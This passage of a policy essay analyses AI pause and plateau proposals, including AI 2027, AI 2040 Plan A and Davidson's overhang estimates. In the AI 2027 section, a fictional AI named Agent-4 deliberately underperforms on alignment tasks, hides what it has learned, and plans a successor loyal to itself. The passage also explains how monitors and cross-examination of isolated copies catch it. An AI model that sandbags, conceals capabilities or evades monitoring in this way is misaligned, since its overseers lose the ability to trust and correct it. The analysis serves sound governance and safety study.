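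Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by a leading developer, which uses up its lead, relatively attractive compared with other ways to pause. It needs no new enforcement body and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a small number of months, while his optimal pause for a 50% risk is at least 1.3 years when AGI is already available. A 3.6-month lead would cover only the first stage of that pause. At his rates, this would lower the risk from 50% to 35%, nearly two thirds of the reduction from the longer pause. The remaining reduction would require competitors to stop too. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres are idle.

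A fixed period would also guard against a pause that never ends. In the simple model, somebody two years into a 4.7-year wait still plans to wait 2.7 more years, provided safety work has kept to its expected pace. Real decision-makers may be less consistent. Bostrom points out that people often put off an unpleasant step each time its date arrives. Even if they were all consistent, each new group in charge may be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

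## Scenarios that stop at human level: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Bostrom's models leave out almost everything about who would have to agree to a pause and what their rivals would do in the meantime. Scenario writers include these details by describing a possible future month by month or year by year, in which the decisions of governments and companies have to make sense given what has already happened.

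The AI Futures Project has published two scenarios relevant to a plateau. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, a company withdraws its best model and slows down. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a much longer stop that its authors want to see.

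### What a scenario is evidence of

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a situation move by move, and got comments from more than 100 people. Work like this is good at exposing steps that don't fit together. While later writing *AI 2040*, the group often wrote up an idea it liked and then found that it contradicted another part of the plan.

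A story can be coherent and still be very unlikely. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Adding an eleventh step, also at 80%, lowers it to under 9%, although the extra detail probably makes the story more convincing. A scenario can therefore show that a route to a good outcome exists, but not how likely that route is to work. The places where a scenario relies on good luck deserve attention, because its writers controlled every event and still needed the luck.

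### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

By September 2027 in the story, the fictional US company OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and thinks roughly 50 times faster. OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and its staff can barely follow the work. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

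Agent-4 is misaligned, largely because checking its answers was difficult. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at hard tasks. A small part of the training aimed to make it honest, but outside a narrow range of questions, that training could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 now plans to design its successor to be loyal to Agent-4.

OpenBrain has no clear proof of any of this. An older model, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4 and finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment tasks when noise is added to them, as if the undisturbed copies were putting effort into sabotage. Detectors that read Agent-4's internal activity keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover, though such detectors also raise false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a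 pause could give DeepCent the lead.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to slow down. In the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote first, OpenBrain keeps going and humanity does not survive.

To investigate Agent-4, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which its copies coordinate, so they have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks and ask each one the same detailed questions about its research, and the answers contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had largely learned how to interpret the inner workings of AI models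 and had hidden this so that it could use the knowledge to shape its successor. OpenBrain then shuts down Agent-4 and restarts older models.

Questioning isolated copies is a clever check because researchers can notice that the answers disagree without understanding the work better than the AI does. It succeeds in this scenario because the copies had not prepared a detailed story in advance, but a real system might have.

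The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in written English, and OpenBrain avoids training that reasoning to look good. This fits the finding by Baker and colleagues that such training can hide a model's cheating without removing it. The change costs a lot of capability. Agent-4 made AI research 70 times faster than people could manage alone, and Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster. Safer-1 is also still misaligned, since most of its training is the same, but people can now read its plans. The later models build on this one:

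| Model | Date in the story | Research speed-up | Can people follow its reasoning? | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50, later 70 | No | Works against OpenBrain |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 | Yes | Misaligned |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Above 20 | Yes | Aligned |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 | No, but Safer-2 can | Good enough safety case |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not stated | No | Researchers disagree |

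After a brief return to weaker models, capabilities grow at full speed again. The strongest model in use is weaker than Agent-4 for at most four months, about as long as the opening stage of Bostrom's pause. Superintelligence arrives with Safer-4, six months after the vote.

The luckiest step in AI 2027 comes between Safer-1 and Safer-2. In about a month, hundreds of researchers find a training method that gives a model the right goals, by trying many versions and comparing the goals they intended with the model's written reasoning. Experiments of this kind give quick feedback, so rapid progress isn't absurd. But it requires that the written reasoning reflect what the model is really doing and that the problem can be solved within weeks.

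By April the human researchers can no longer keep up. The safety case for Safer-4 seems sound, but AI systems wrote most of it and most of the tests. Some staff beg for more time, and OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The company relies on results that nobody has validated, but this causes no harm because Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

A box beside the story in *AI 2027* is headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending to show what they thought was the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They preferred slowing down to racing, but they did not endorse many of the other decisions in the ending, and they promised quite different policy proposals in later work.

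### The US–China deal in *AI 2040*

Those proposals became *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen, Greenblatt and three others wrote for the AI Futures Project. "Plan A" is also the name of the most cooperative option in Greenblatt's earlier list. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

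Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario assumes American leaders make only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and cheats when that helps them. After a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s, the US government concludes that it can't control events while racing China, and proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

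Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They begin with new chips, which are fairly easy to control because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. They then look for the chips already in use. Most of these are in data centres too big to hide easily, and the governments can trace many others through customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries move the chips they find to licensed data centres, where each can send inspectors and install equipment that shows what the other is running. The equipment would take a year or two to develop.

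The plan allows for a government that hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to build a military AI. The project calculates that this effort would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The 98.5% figure is hard to test, though, because undiscovered chips can't be counted. If inspectors located only 94%, a cheating government could have four times as much hidden computing power as the plan allows for and would presumably need less time.

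Companies would also have to disclose the activity of their frontier training data centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The project calls this total research transparency. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. *AI 2040* predicts that disclosure would speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a supportive post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that each side could trust the safety of its systems without fearing that the other was cutting corners to get ahead.

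Publication would also weaken the commercial reason to invent better algorithms, since competitors would see them at once. The project wants this effect because nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm, and a secret programme could use a leaked one.

### A ceiling that rises and then stops

The countries let AI keep improving after they sign the deal. From the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models in the monitored data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate and time. The resulting models are available worldwide. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit, with AI at about the level of the best human experts in nearly every field. The AI Futures Project calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

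*AI 2040* would stop later than the Plan C roadmap, which stops as soon as AI systems are capable enough to take over safety work. It would continue to roughly the highest level that people could still control. Stronger systems do more useful work, and a deal between governments leaves time to use it. But stopping this late removes most of the margin for error, because a company that overestimates how far it can keep control has already gone too far when it stops.

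*Introducing Plan A* also gives reasons for not stopping earlier or moving more slowly. Arms agreements decay, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A secret programme would eventually catch up. Better chips and algorithms would let ever smaller groups train dangerous models, until no inspection could find them all. People would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might reduce. The plan therefore has a decade or two to succeed, and a fifty-year stop would be too long.

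Life changes very quickly during the stop. The AI systems take over most office work, cure diseases and raise economic growth to double-digit or even triple-digit annual rates. Americans receive a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The scenario limits robots and computing power so that growth doesn't start a new arms race. The fast growth and the dividend also make the stop easier for governments to defend, since voters who are getting rich have less reason to demand that it end early.

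### How people would check the alignment work

Companies use billions of these AI systems for alignment research. At first nobody knows whether to trust them, so the early research focuses on making them trustworthy enough to do the rest. Until then, the plan relies mainly on containment for safety, keeping the AIs in secure, closely watched data centres that they could not escape even if they tried.

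*Introducing Plan A* describes the later work as tens of billions of researcher-years. If 100,000 people did nothing but check it for five years, each year of one person's checking would have to cover at least 20,000 years of AI research. People could not check every result individually, so they would have to establish that the AI researchers were reliable or get results in a form that is easy to check. Alexander's best case takes the second approach: the research replaces today's machine learning with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove is aligned.

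The project's alignment roadmap describes how people might establish reliability. It was a rough draft for Plan C, but its methods would also apply to a longer stop. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, researchers first have to rule out scheming, because a schemer would deliberately distort any test. After that, they can learn a lot from ordinary tests of behaviour and train systems to do better on them.

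Scheming is hard to study because schemers try not to be caught. The roadmap proposes using "misalignment analogies", models that resemble a schemer in some useful way. The closest analogy would be a real schemer that emerged from normal training and was caught. Researchers could also rig a training process to produce a schemer, or train a model to act as they imagine a schemer would. Some analogies are more abstract. In one experiment, a model expressed conservative views only when it was confident that the user was conservative. It wasn't scheming, but its behaviour depended on its audience, as a schemer's would.

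Researchers can then try to remove the planted behaviour and see whether it comes back. They can run many such trials, but the artificial cases may be so unlike real scheming that the results don't carry over. Real schemers would be better evidence, but researchers may never catch any. A plateau doesn't remove this problem, though it gives researchers years to collect a wider range of cases.

Conceptual research needs different tests because it has no answer key. The roadmap suggests a few ways to make one. Experts could judge the AI's work on questions they know well, or compare it with unpublished research. Researchers could also make a model forget an idea, or train it on a limited set of texts, and see whether it rediscovers known ideas. They would train the model on some kinds of task and test it on others, so that a good score was less likely to come from practice on the test.

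If a model that had never seen Carlsmith's division of alignment research produced something equally useful, that would be good evidence that it can reason well about a confusing subject. It would be weaker evidence that the model can reason well about the next question, which no person has answered. The AI Futures Project accepts that making AI systems competent at philosophy may be very difficult and wishes it had thought about this more carefully. Its answer in Plan A is mostly to allow more time. Many people would have access to human-level systems for years, and the project hopes they would make progress.

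Outside researchers would have more to examine than they do now, but perhaps not what they need most, which is the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). One reader of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, would rather have the weights than the code and data that produced them. Most techniques for looking inside a model need only the weights, and it is hard to tell from the training data whether a model will cheat on a particular task. The project prefers to publish code because a secret programme could abuse released weights more easily. It also concedes that only AI systems could fully audit the database that would hold most of the training data. Part of the checking would therefore depend on the kind of system being checked.

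### What would end the stop

Ending the stop involves two decisions that require different evidence. People first have to decide whether the AI systems of the mid-2030s are trustworthy enough to take on a protected role in government. Later, those systems have to decide whether anyone knows how to build a safe superintelligence.

In *AI 2040*, governments are confident enough by about 2040 to hand AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. An AI would control the nuclear weapons, for example, and refuse an order to launch them in a coup. Elected leaders and other rulers would still make policy. The handover should greatly reduce the risk that countries break the deal or go to war, which were the main reasons to hurry. The AIs could then take as long as they needed over superintelligence. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion starts soon after the handover, but Alexander says this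 is only for the sake of the story. He thinks people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they say they need it.

All the time pressure therefore falls on the first decision, the one that people have to make themselves. Alexander describes roughly ten years of work with human-level systems, but the scenario's own dates, from the mid-2030s to 2040, leave only about five. If the evidence were still ambiguous in 2040, governments would have to extend a deal that was getting harder to maintain or hand over control without being sure.

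Redwood Research, whose work the roadmap builds on, sets a demanding condition for the handover. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must be aligned and effective enough at the important tasks, including aligning the next generation and making good strategic decisions. The roadmap describes this as being good enough to create successors that are more aligned, wiser and more competent than they are. Small faults would then shrink from one generation to the next. But people would have to judge this from the first generation alone, because they would no longer be in charge of making the later ones.

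The roadmap also considers not handing over at all. Governments could use the AIs to develop whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a human brain that could think at the speed of an AI. Such minds could then judge the difficult research. One author guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years, huge amounts of AI labour and perhaps trillions of dollars. A company that is months ahead would have almost no hope of finishing in time, but the work could just fit into a stop as long as Plan A's.

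### Whether millions of expert AIs would stay at human level

Under the plan, governments would run millions, and later billions, of AIs that are as good as the best human scientists, and prevent anyone from using them to build better ones. Sceptics doubt that this is possible for years, because AI research is one of the things such systems do best. Even if nobody tried to improve the AIs, their work on faster software or more efficient chips could reveal how to do so.

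Limits on computing power are the best available answer. AIs doing research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. In *AI 2027*, the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do as much thinking as about 15 million people, yet progress is only 50 times faster because the company lacks the chips for enough experiments. If that is roughly right, governments that control what runs in the data centres also control most of what the AIs can discover. Publishing research openly would also help, since many outsiders could notice forbidden research.

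This is a reasonable defence against large training runs but a weaker one against new research ideas. The authors agree with critics that safety and capability research overlap, so inspectors would often be looking at work that belongs to both. For example, a better method for making models follow instructions would be a success for the plan but would also make the next model more capable. Davidson has raised the related worry that chips and algorithms would build up during the stop, making it more dangerous if the stop broke down.

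### How much a plan should fix in advance

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and once worked for the UK government, objects to having a grand plan. Governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, but he thinks Plan A commits them to a detailed course and leaves too little room for the trial and error by which societies normally adapt. He would take precautions against a narrow set of risks, such as biological weapons, and deal with other problems as they arise. He adds that researchers learn about a technology by developing it, and that a pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have left everyone much worse off.

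The AI Futures Project argues in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the plan allows more trial and error because it adds about ten years to study the systems and try out rules. Under the plan, companies would work on alignment in their own ways, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous practices. The project agrees with Krier about GPT-2 and says this is why it would raise capability for several more years before stopping.

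The project seems right about learning from the AI systems themselves, but it is less convincing about the deal. Governments would have to take the very large steps of publishing nearly all research and moving the world's AI chips to inspected sites near the start, before they had learned much. A reader made this point under the project's reply, and the project said it would also accept milder forms of transparency.

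Krier also worries about giving the state so much power, because governments could use equipment for monitoring data centres as a tool of repression. He points to related work by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. The project answers that the US government can already take control of AI companies or block their products, and that publication would let the public and foreign governments see what only Washington can see now. This is only a partial answer, because a president who uses those powers today loses political support and may be defeated in court, whereas routine monitoring would carry little of either risk. Krier doubts that the Chinese state would let its citizens see how regulators reached a decision.

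Krier credits Ngo with the argument that scenarios blur description, prediction and recommendation, and that their detail makes them seem more coherent than they are. The project considers Ngo's criticism constructive, along with criticism from Davidson and the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, and admits that it would have liked to separate prediction from recommendation better. It defends scenarios by arguing that most policy papers avoid definite claims about the future. That is a good reason to write scenarios, but it doesn't make the events in them more probable. Krier notes that critics found many wrong predictions in *AI 2027*, especially about government.

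The politics may well be the least reliable part. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the US government would not take over the AI companies, given that voters dislike them, the law might allow it, and candidates would compete to offer the simplest solution. The president does something close to this in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but in Plan A the companies stay private. A government that owned the leading developer might care more about winning than about a shared limit on capabilities.

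### People who explain away the evidence

Even perfect inspection would not help if the people in charge misread the findings. The project's appendix on how the plan could fail is largely about this danger, and it describes cases in which somebody could have seen the problem. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, officials who want the project to succeed underestimate the risks in a safety case and approve it, or a leader decides it is time to push ahead and dares the rest of the world to object.

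Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed. This gives both a reason not to cheat, but no reason to reject a weak safety case that both would like to accept. Publication is a better safeguard against that, because independent researchers could examine the evidence and say publicly that it was inadequate. It would help only if decision-makers listened to them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team had assembled its evidence before the leak, and managers still found reasons to wait.

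It would help if the governments agreed before the stop which results would justify the handover, because an official who wanted to relax the standard would then have to do so openly. The roadmap describes the kinds of test such a rule might use but doesn't include pass marks, which would be very hard to set before the systems exist.

### What the stop would cost the AIs

The case for Plan A covers benefits and risks to people but not harms to the AIs, which some critics consider a serious omission. Billions of systems as intellectually able as the best human scientists would spend years working under guard. Researchers would deliberately make some of them misaligned to study them, and would deceive others to see how they behaved.

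This objection has force only if such systems have interests that matter morally, and nobody knows whether they do. If they do, there are so many of them that even a slight harm to each would add up to a serious harm, and a longer stop would make it worse. Alexander says that people should be ready to trade with AIs that make progress towards escaping instead of treating them purely as enemies. But such trades are meant to keep people safe, and an AI that never tried to escape would get nothing from them.

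### Kokotajlo's own doubts

Kokotajlo doubts that people will solve the problems in time. He told 80,000 Hours that a loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing as they do now, because progress would be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand. Rodriguez and Cox write in their summary of the interview that he offers Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction. The handover in *AI 2040* succeeds only after governments have ended the race, and the scenario assumes that American leaders will choose to end it.

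## Whether a plateau can be held while chips and algorithms improve

An agreement like Plan A would limit how capable AI models may become, but it would not stop factories from making chips, and the AI Futures Project wants them to make far more. Researchers would also keep finding better algorithms, some of them through safety research. Capability could therefore creep up even while every government kept to the agreement, and it could jump if the agreement collapsed.

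### How a frozen model can still do more

Suppose a company stops at a model that does research about as well as a skilled person, and owns enough chips to run 100,000 copies of it. With 100 times as many chips, it can run ten million copies. If its engineers then find a way to run each copy on a quarter of the computing power, it can run 40 million. It could also run fewer copies and make each one think faster. The company gets far more research done, even though no copy is cleverer than before.

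Extra copies also raise the odds of success on a single task. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 22 independent attempts have a 90% chance of including at least one success. Extra attempts are useful only when somebody can tell which one worked, so chip growth during a plateau would most help the quickly checked work that already advances faster than alignment research.

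Freezing the number of chips would not by itself freeze capability, because a better training method yields a stronger model from the same chips. Freezing the algorithms might not either, because some of them become more useful as computing power grows. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that did little for small models and much more for large ones. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range, helped at every size. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, reports that many past improvements helped more at larger scale. It treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithms will fail unless governments also limit computing power.

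Some algorithmic progress would also come from alignment research, which the AI Futures Project allows for in its model of the 2030s. Plan A relies on compulsory publication and bans by regulators to slow other algorithmic progress. According to a reader of the project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors has since accepted on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

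Another reader was pessimistic about this and imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a dataset that makes its AI "smoother" to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, several rivals have copied the technique, nothing terrible has happened, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. In this imagined case, capability rises even though no one breaks the agreement in a way that would justify a crisis. The reader guessed that regulation of this sort would slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two.

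### Davidson's overhang calculation

An overhang is a stock of chips or algorithms that builds up during a pause and could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Plan A's chips would be doing approved work, but if the agreement collapsed, their owners could switch them to an unrestricted race. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson calls this build-up "dry tinder" and estimated its effect in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026).

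Davidson took his growth rates for computing power from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario, the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033. That multiplies it by about 126 over the three years, which Davidson rounds to 100. One more year at the same rate and six at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (the middle of the project's range for later years) multiply it by about 80, which he also rounds to 100. By 2040 the world has roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030.

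He also attributes to the project an estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. By 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would run 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030 would then take about 15 days in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. One year is a round number chosen for illustration, though Kokotajlo's estimate is similar, at between a few months and a year.

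The result depends heavily on the fivefold figure. In an August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the computing power would make progress only about three times faster. The table shows the result for four values of the figure, each applied to the same one-year explosion.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
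|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91 days | 23 days |
| 3 times (Kokotajlo's guess) | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times (Davidson's calculation) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 10 times (progress proportional to computing power) | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |

The more tightly computing power limits progress, the more extra chips speed up the explosion. But a tight limit also means that the explosion would have been slow to begin with. For example, if progress is proportional to computing power, an explosion that would have taken ten years with the chips of 2030 would take 37 days with the chips of 2033. Davidson worries most about this kind of case, in which the build-up creates a fast explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

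The 53-minute figure isn't realistic because some research steps take calendar time, as a reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out on LessWrong. More chips don't shorten a week-long wait for a result. If 5% of the one-year explosion, about 18 days, is spent on such waiting, Davidson's 15 days become 32, and his 14 hours become 19 days. An explosion lasting weeks therefore seems plausible for the early 2030s. For one to take less than a day, AI systems would have to remove nearly every delay from research and get this right the first time.

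Unused algorithmic improvements would also build up. Companies in Plan A may study a new method, but they must publish it and need permission to use it. A country that broke the agreement could adopt every unapproved method at once. If these made each chip ten times as productive, the gain would equal that from another tenfold increase in chips. More countries and companies would also become able to attempt an intelligence explosion during the 2030s, so more of them would have to hold back, and each would have more reason to fear that another was about to try.

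How heavily this counts against a plateau depends on what would happen without one. Davidson notes that if the default path is already 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. If the default risk is 10%, it can. The break-even point is easy to work out. A plateau lowers the overall risk as long as its chance of collapsing is below

(risk without a plateau − risk if it holds) ÷ (risk if it collapses − risk if it holds)

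A pessimist who puts these risks at 70% without a plateau, 10% if it holds and 90% if it collapses should favor trying a plateau unless it is more than 75% likely to collapse. An optimist who puts them at 10%, 5% and 50% should reject any plateau with more than an 11% chance of collapsing. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree about the overhang can disagree about the plan. Kokotajlo is closer to the pessimist. According to 80,000 Hours, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

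### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes to deal with the overhang by making the new chips easy to destroy. Its plan, mutually assured compute destruction, is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country to keep running. If China detected that the United States had broken the agreement, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres.

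Kokotajlo described this to Lawfare as a fail-safe that makes the plan less risky, though the plan could go ahead without it. He thinks that if the agreement collapsed, frightened governments might well fire missiles at each other's data centres, which could start a world war. Kill switches would give them a less violent way to get the same result. The countries would keep the data centres they had when they signed, so the world would return to roughly where it started.

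The idea has a precedent in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in which states, without needing any agreement, sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objected that such deterrence is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Plan A would put inspectors inside the data centres, which should make a rival's activity much easier to see, but Davidson still doubts that the threat of sabotage would work.

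Davidson doubts that cheating would be detected in time because an intelligence explosion could be so short. If it takes 15 days, a three-day delay in noticing it uses up a fifth of the time. If it takes 14 hours, it is over before anyone notices. A cheating country could also copy its model's weights out of the data centres during the explosion, so that it kept a head start even after losing the chips. And it could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with this, but he admits that people need to study those weaknesses to fix them.

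The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful about monitoring in general, concluding that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres, plus a jointly verified centre that could check computations without revealing their contents. That is encouraging for an agreement that gives inspectors a month to reach a conclusion, but deterring an intelligence explosion that lasts days requires an answer within hours. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it takes up a lot of physical space. By the same reasoning, inspectors would find it harder to spot a banned algorithm running in a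 licensed building than to find a secret building.

Even fast detection might not produce a clear verdict. A critical review on LessWrong, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, contrasts the plan with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect missiles in flight. With AI, the warning might be a consensus among experts who are notorious for disagreeing. The reviewer thinks leaders would therefore conclude that a rival might destroy their chips for some unrelated reason. China might do it because its economy depended less on AI chips, or an unstable American president might do it on a whim. The reviewer also complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome better rules, and that publishing research under the threat of destruction would still be a significant improvement on the present. That may be right,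 but a government would probably want the rules before it gave a rival the power to damage its economy.

Carrying out the threat might also take too long. Davidson imagines a country secretly disabling the kill switches and then flying in troops to defend its data centres, so he would ban each country's military from going near its own data centres. Kokotajlo relies mainly on location to guard against sabotaged switches, since China could easily overrun data centres in Mongolia and the United States could do the same in Canada. He expects the owners to destroy their chips rather than let the enemy capture them. Relying on location works less well with three powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach and some within America's. The United States could then no longer stop a European project by itself, and could do nothing about a joint project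 by Europe and China.

Davidson is most worried that a government would choose not to punish cheating. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from striking. Here the same fear would keep China from destroying American data centres in response to cheating, because it would lose its own. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. Davidson cites the project's figures for 2040, in which the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, beyond the reach of the agreement, and the United States has 80% of these and China 8%. If only the stored chips were left, China would go from having more than half of America's computing power to having a tenth of it.

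The economic cost would also be enormous. Countries would have to give up their chip factories, which could soon replace the chips, and their robots, which could soon rebuild the factories. In the scenario, chip factories and robots make up most of the physical economy by the 2030s. Davidson points out that Nvidia, the chip designer, successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and the lobbying against giving these up would be far stronger.

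Kokotajlo partly answers this with his account of what would happen in Mongolia. China would have a motive to seize American data centres if it could gain their chips, and the American owners would have a motive to destroy them first, so nobody would have to wreck an economy purely to uphold a treaty. But he expects this only when people are truly afraid that the other side is about to build superintelligence and attack. A slow or ambiguous breach might not frighten anyone in time.

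Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also make mistakes much more dangerous. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of destroying the data centres by mistake would be about 10% over a decade. Governments would also have to trust AI systems with weapons during a pause meant to find out whether such systems can be trusted.

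If the threat failed and a race began, China would be much better placed than it is today, because under the plan it would have nearly caught up on chips and had access to everyone's published algorithms. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory could end in a single global dictatorship. He still believes that Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

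### Hold the algorithms or hold the chips

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. The two approaches compare as follows:

| | Hold algorithms, add chips (Plan A) | Hold chips, improve algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed safety advantage | AI can get stronger while its reasoning stays readable | Much less overhang if the agreement collapses |
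| Main weakness | A collapse leads to a very fast race | New algorithms can leak to secret projects |
| Switching to the other approach | Governments must destroy data centres and factories | Governments must build chips, which takes time |

Readable reasoning is a serious advantage of Plan A. A developer with plenty of chips can make a model stronger by making it bigger, and leave it to reason in ordinary language that people and monitoring systems can follow. A developer short of chips has more reason to adopt "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numerical codes that people can't read. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage, but he expects people to have to align neuralese systems eventually. Under his approach, they would develop those systems with help from weaker, readable AIs and with fewer chips available to fuel a rapid jump in capabilities.

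Leaks are the largest problem for his approach. To limit them, he would improve security, favour algorithms that work well only with huge amounts of computing power, and design official software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other chips. Some of his readers at Forethought were unconvinced. One called software much less predictable than chips, because somebody might invent a kind of AI that learns from few examples and keeps learning after training. The AI Futures Project met a similar objection in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The reply was that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the leading models use seem to have been rare.

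Both approaches require governments to police algorithms. Under Plan A they must hold back most new methods, and under Davidson's approach they must decide which ones to allow. The imagined Indian case suggests they would do this badly. Mistakes would do less harm in a world with few chips, which seems to be the strongest reason for holding chips first. Davidson's own argument for holding chips first is that it keeps more options open. Governments don't yet know whether they can detect cheating within hours or find every secret project. If they freeze chips first and that works badly, they can build more. If they start with a chip boom and learn that the deterrent doesn't work, they will have to persuade voters and companies to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world. He is not sure which approach is safer overall, and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

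A more drastic version, proposed by a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories and the machines that print the finest circuits, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another. The AI Futures Project said this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, might become the leader in a world without them. The commenter answered that AI chips mostly wear out after about five years and that governments willing to destroy their own factories would bomb anyone they caught cheating.

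### How far slower chip growth slows capability

A freeze on chips would delay AI progress only slightly if software kept improving at full speed without new chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how closely software progress is tied to chips. They used METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. Both the time horizon and computing power have grown exponentially since 2019.

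In their model, the horizon depends on training computing power and on algorithms, and money spent on computing power also speeds up algorithmic progress. A simplified version shows what follows. Let g be the growth rate of computing power, and suppose algorithms improve at k × g. The horizon then grows at

a × g + b × k × g = (a + bk) × g

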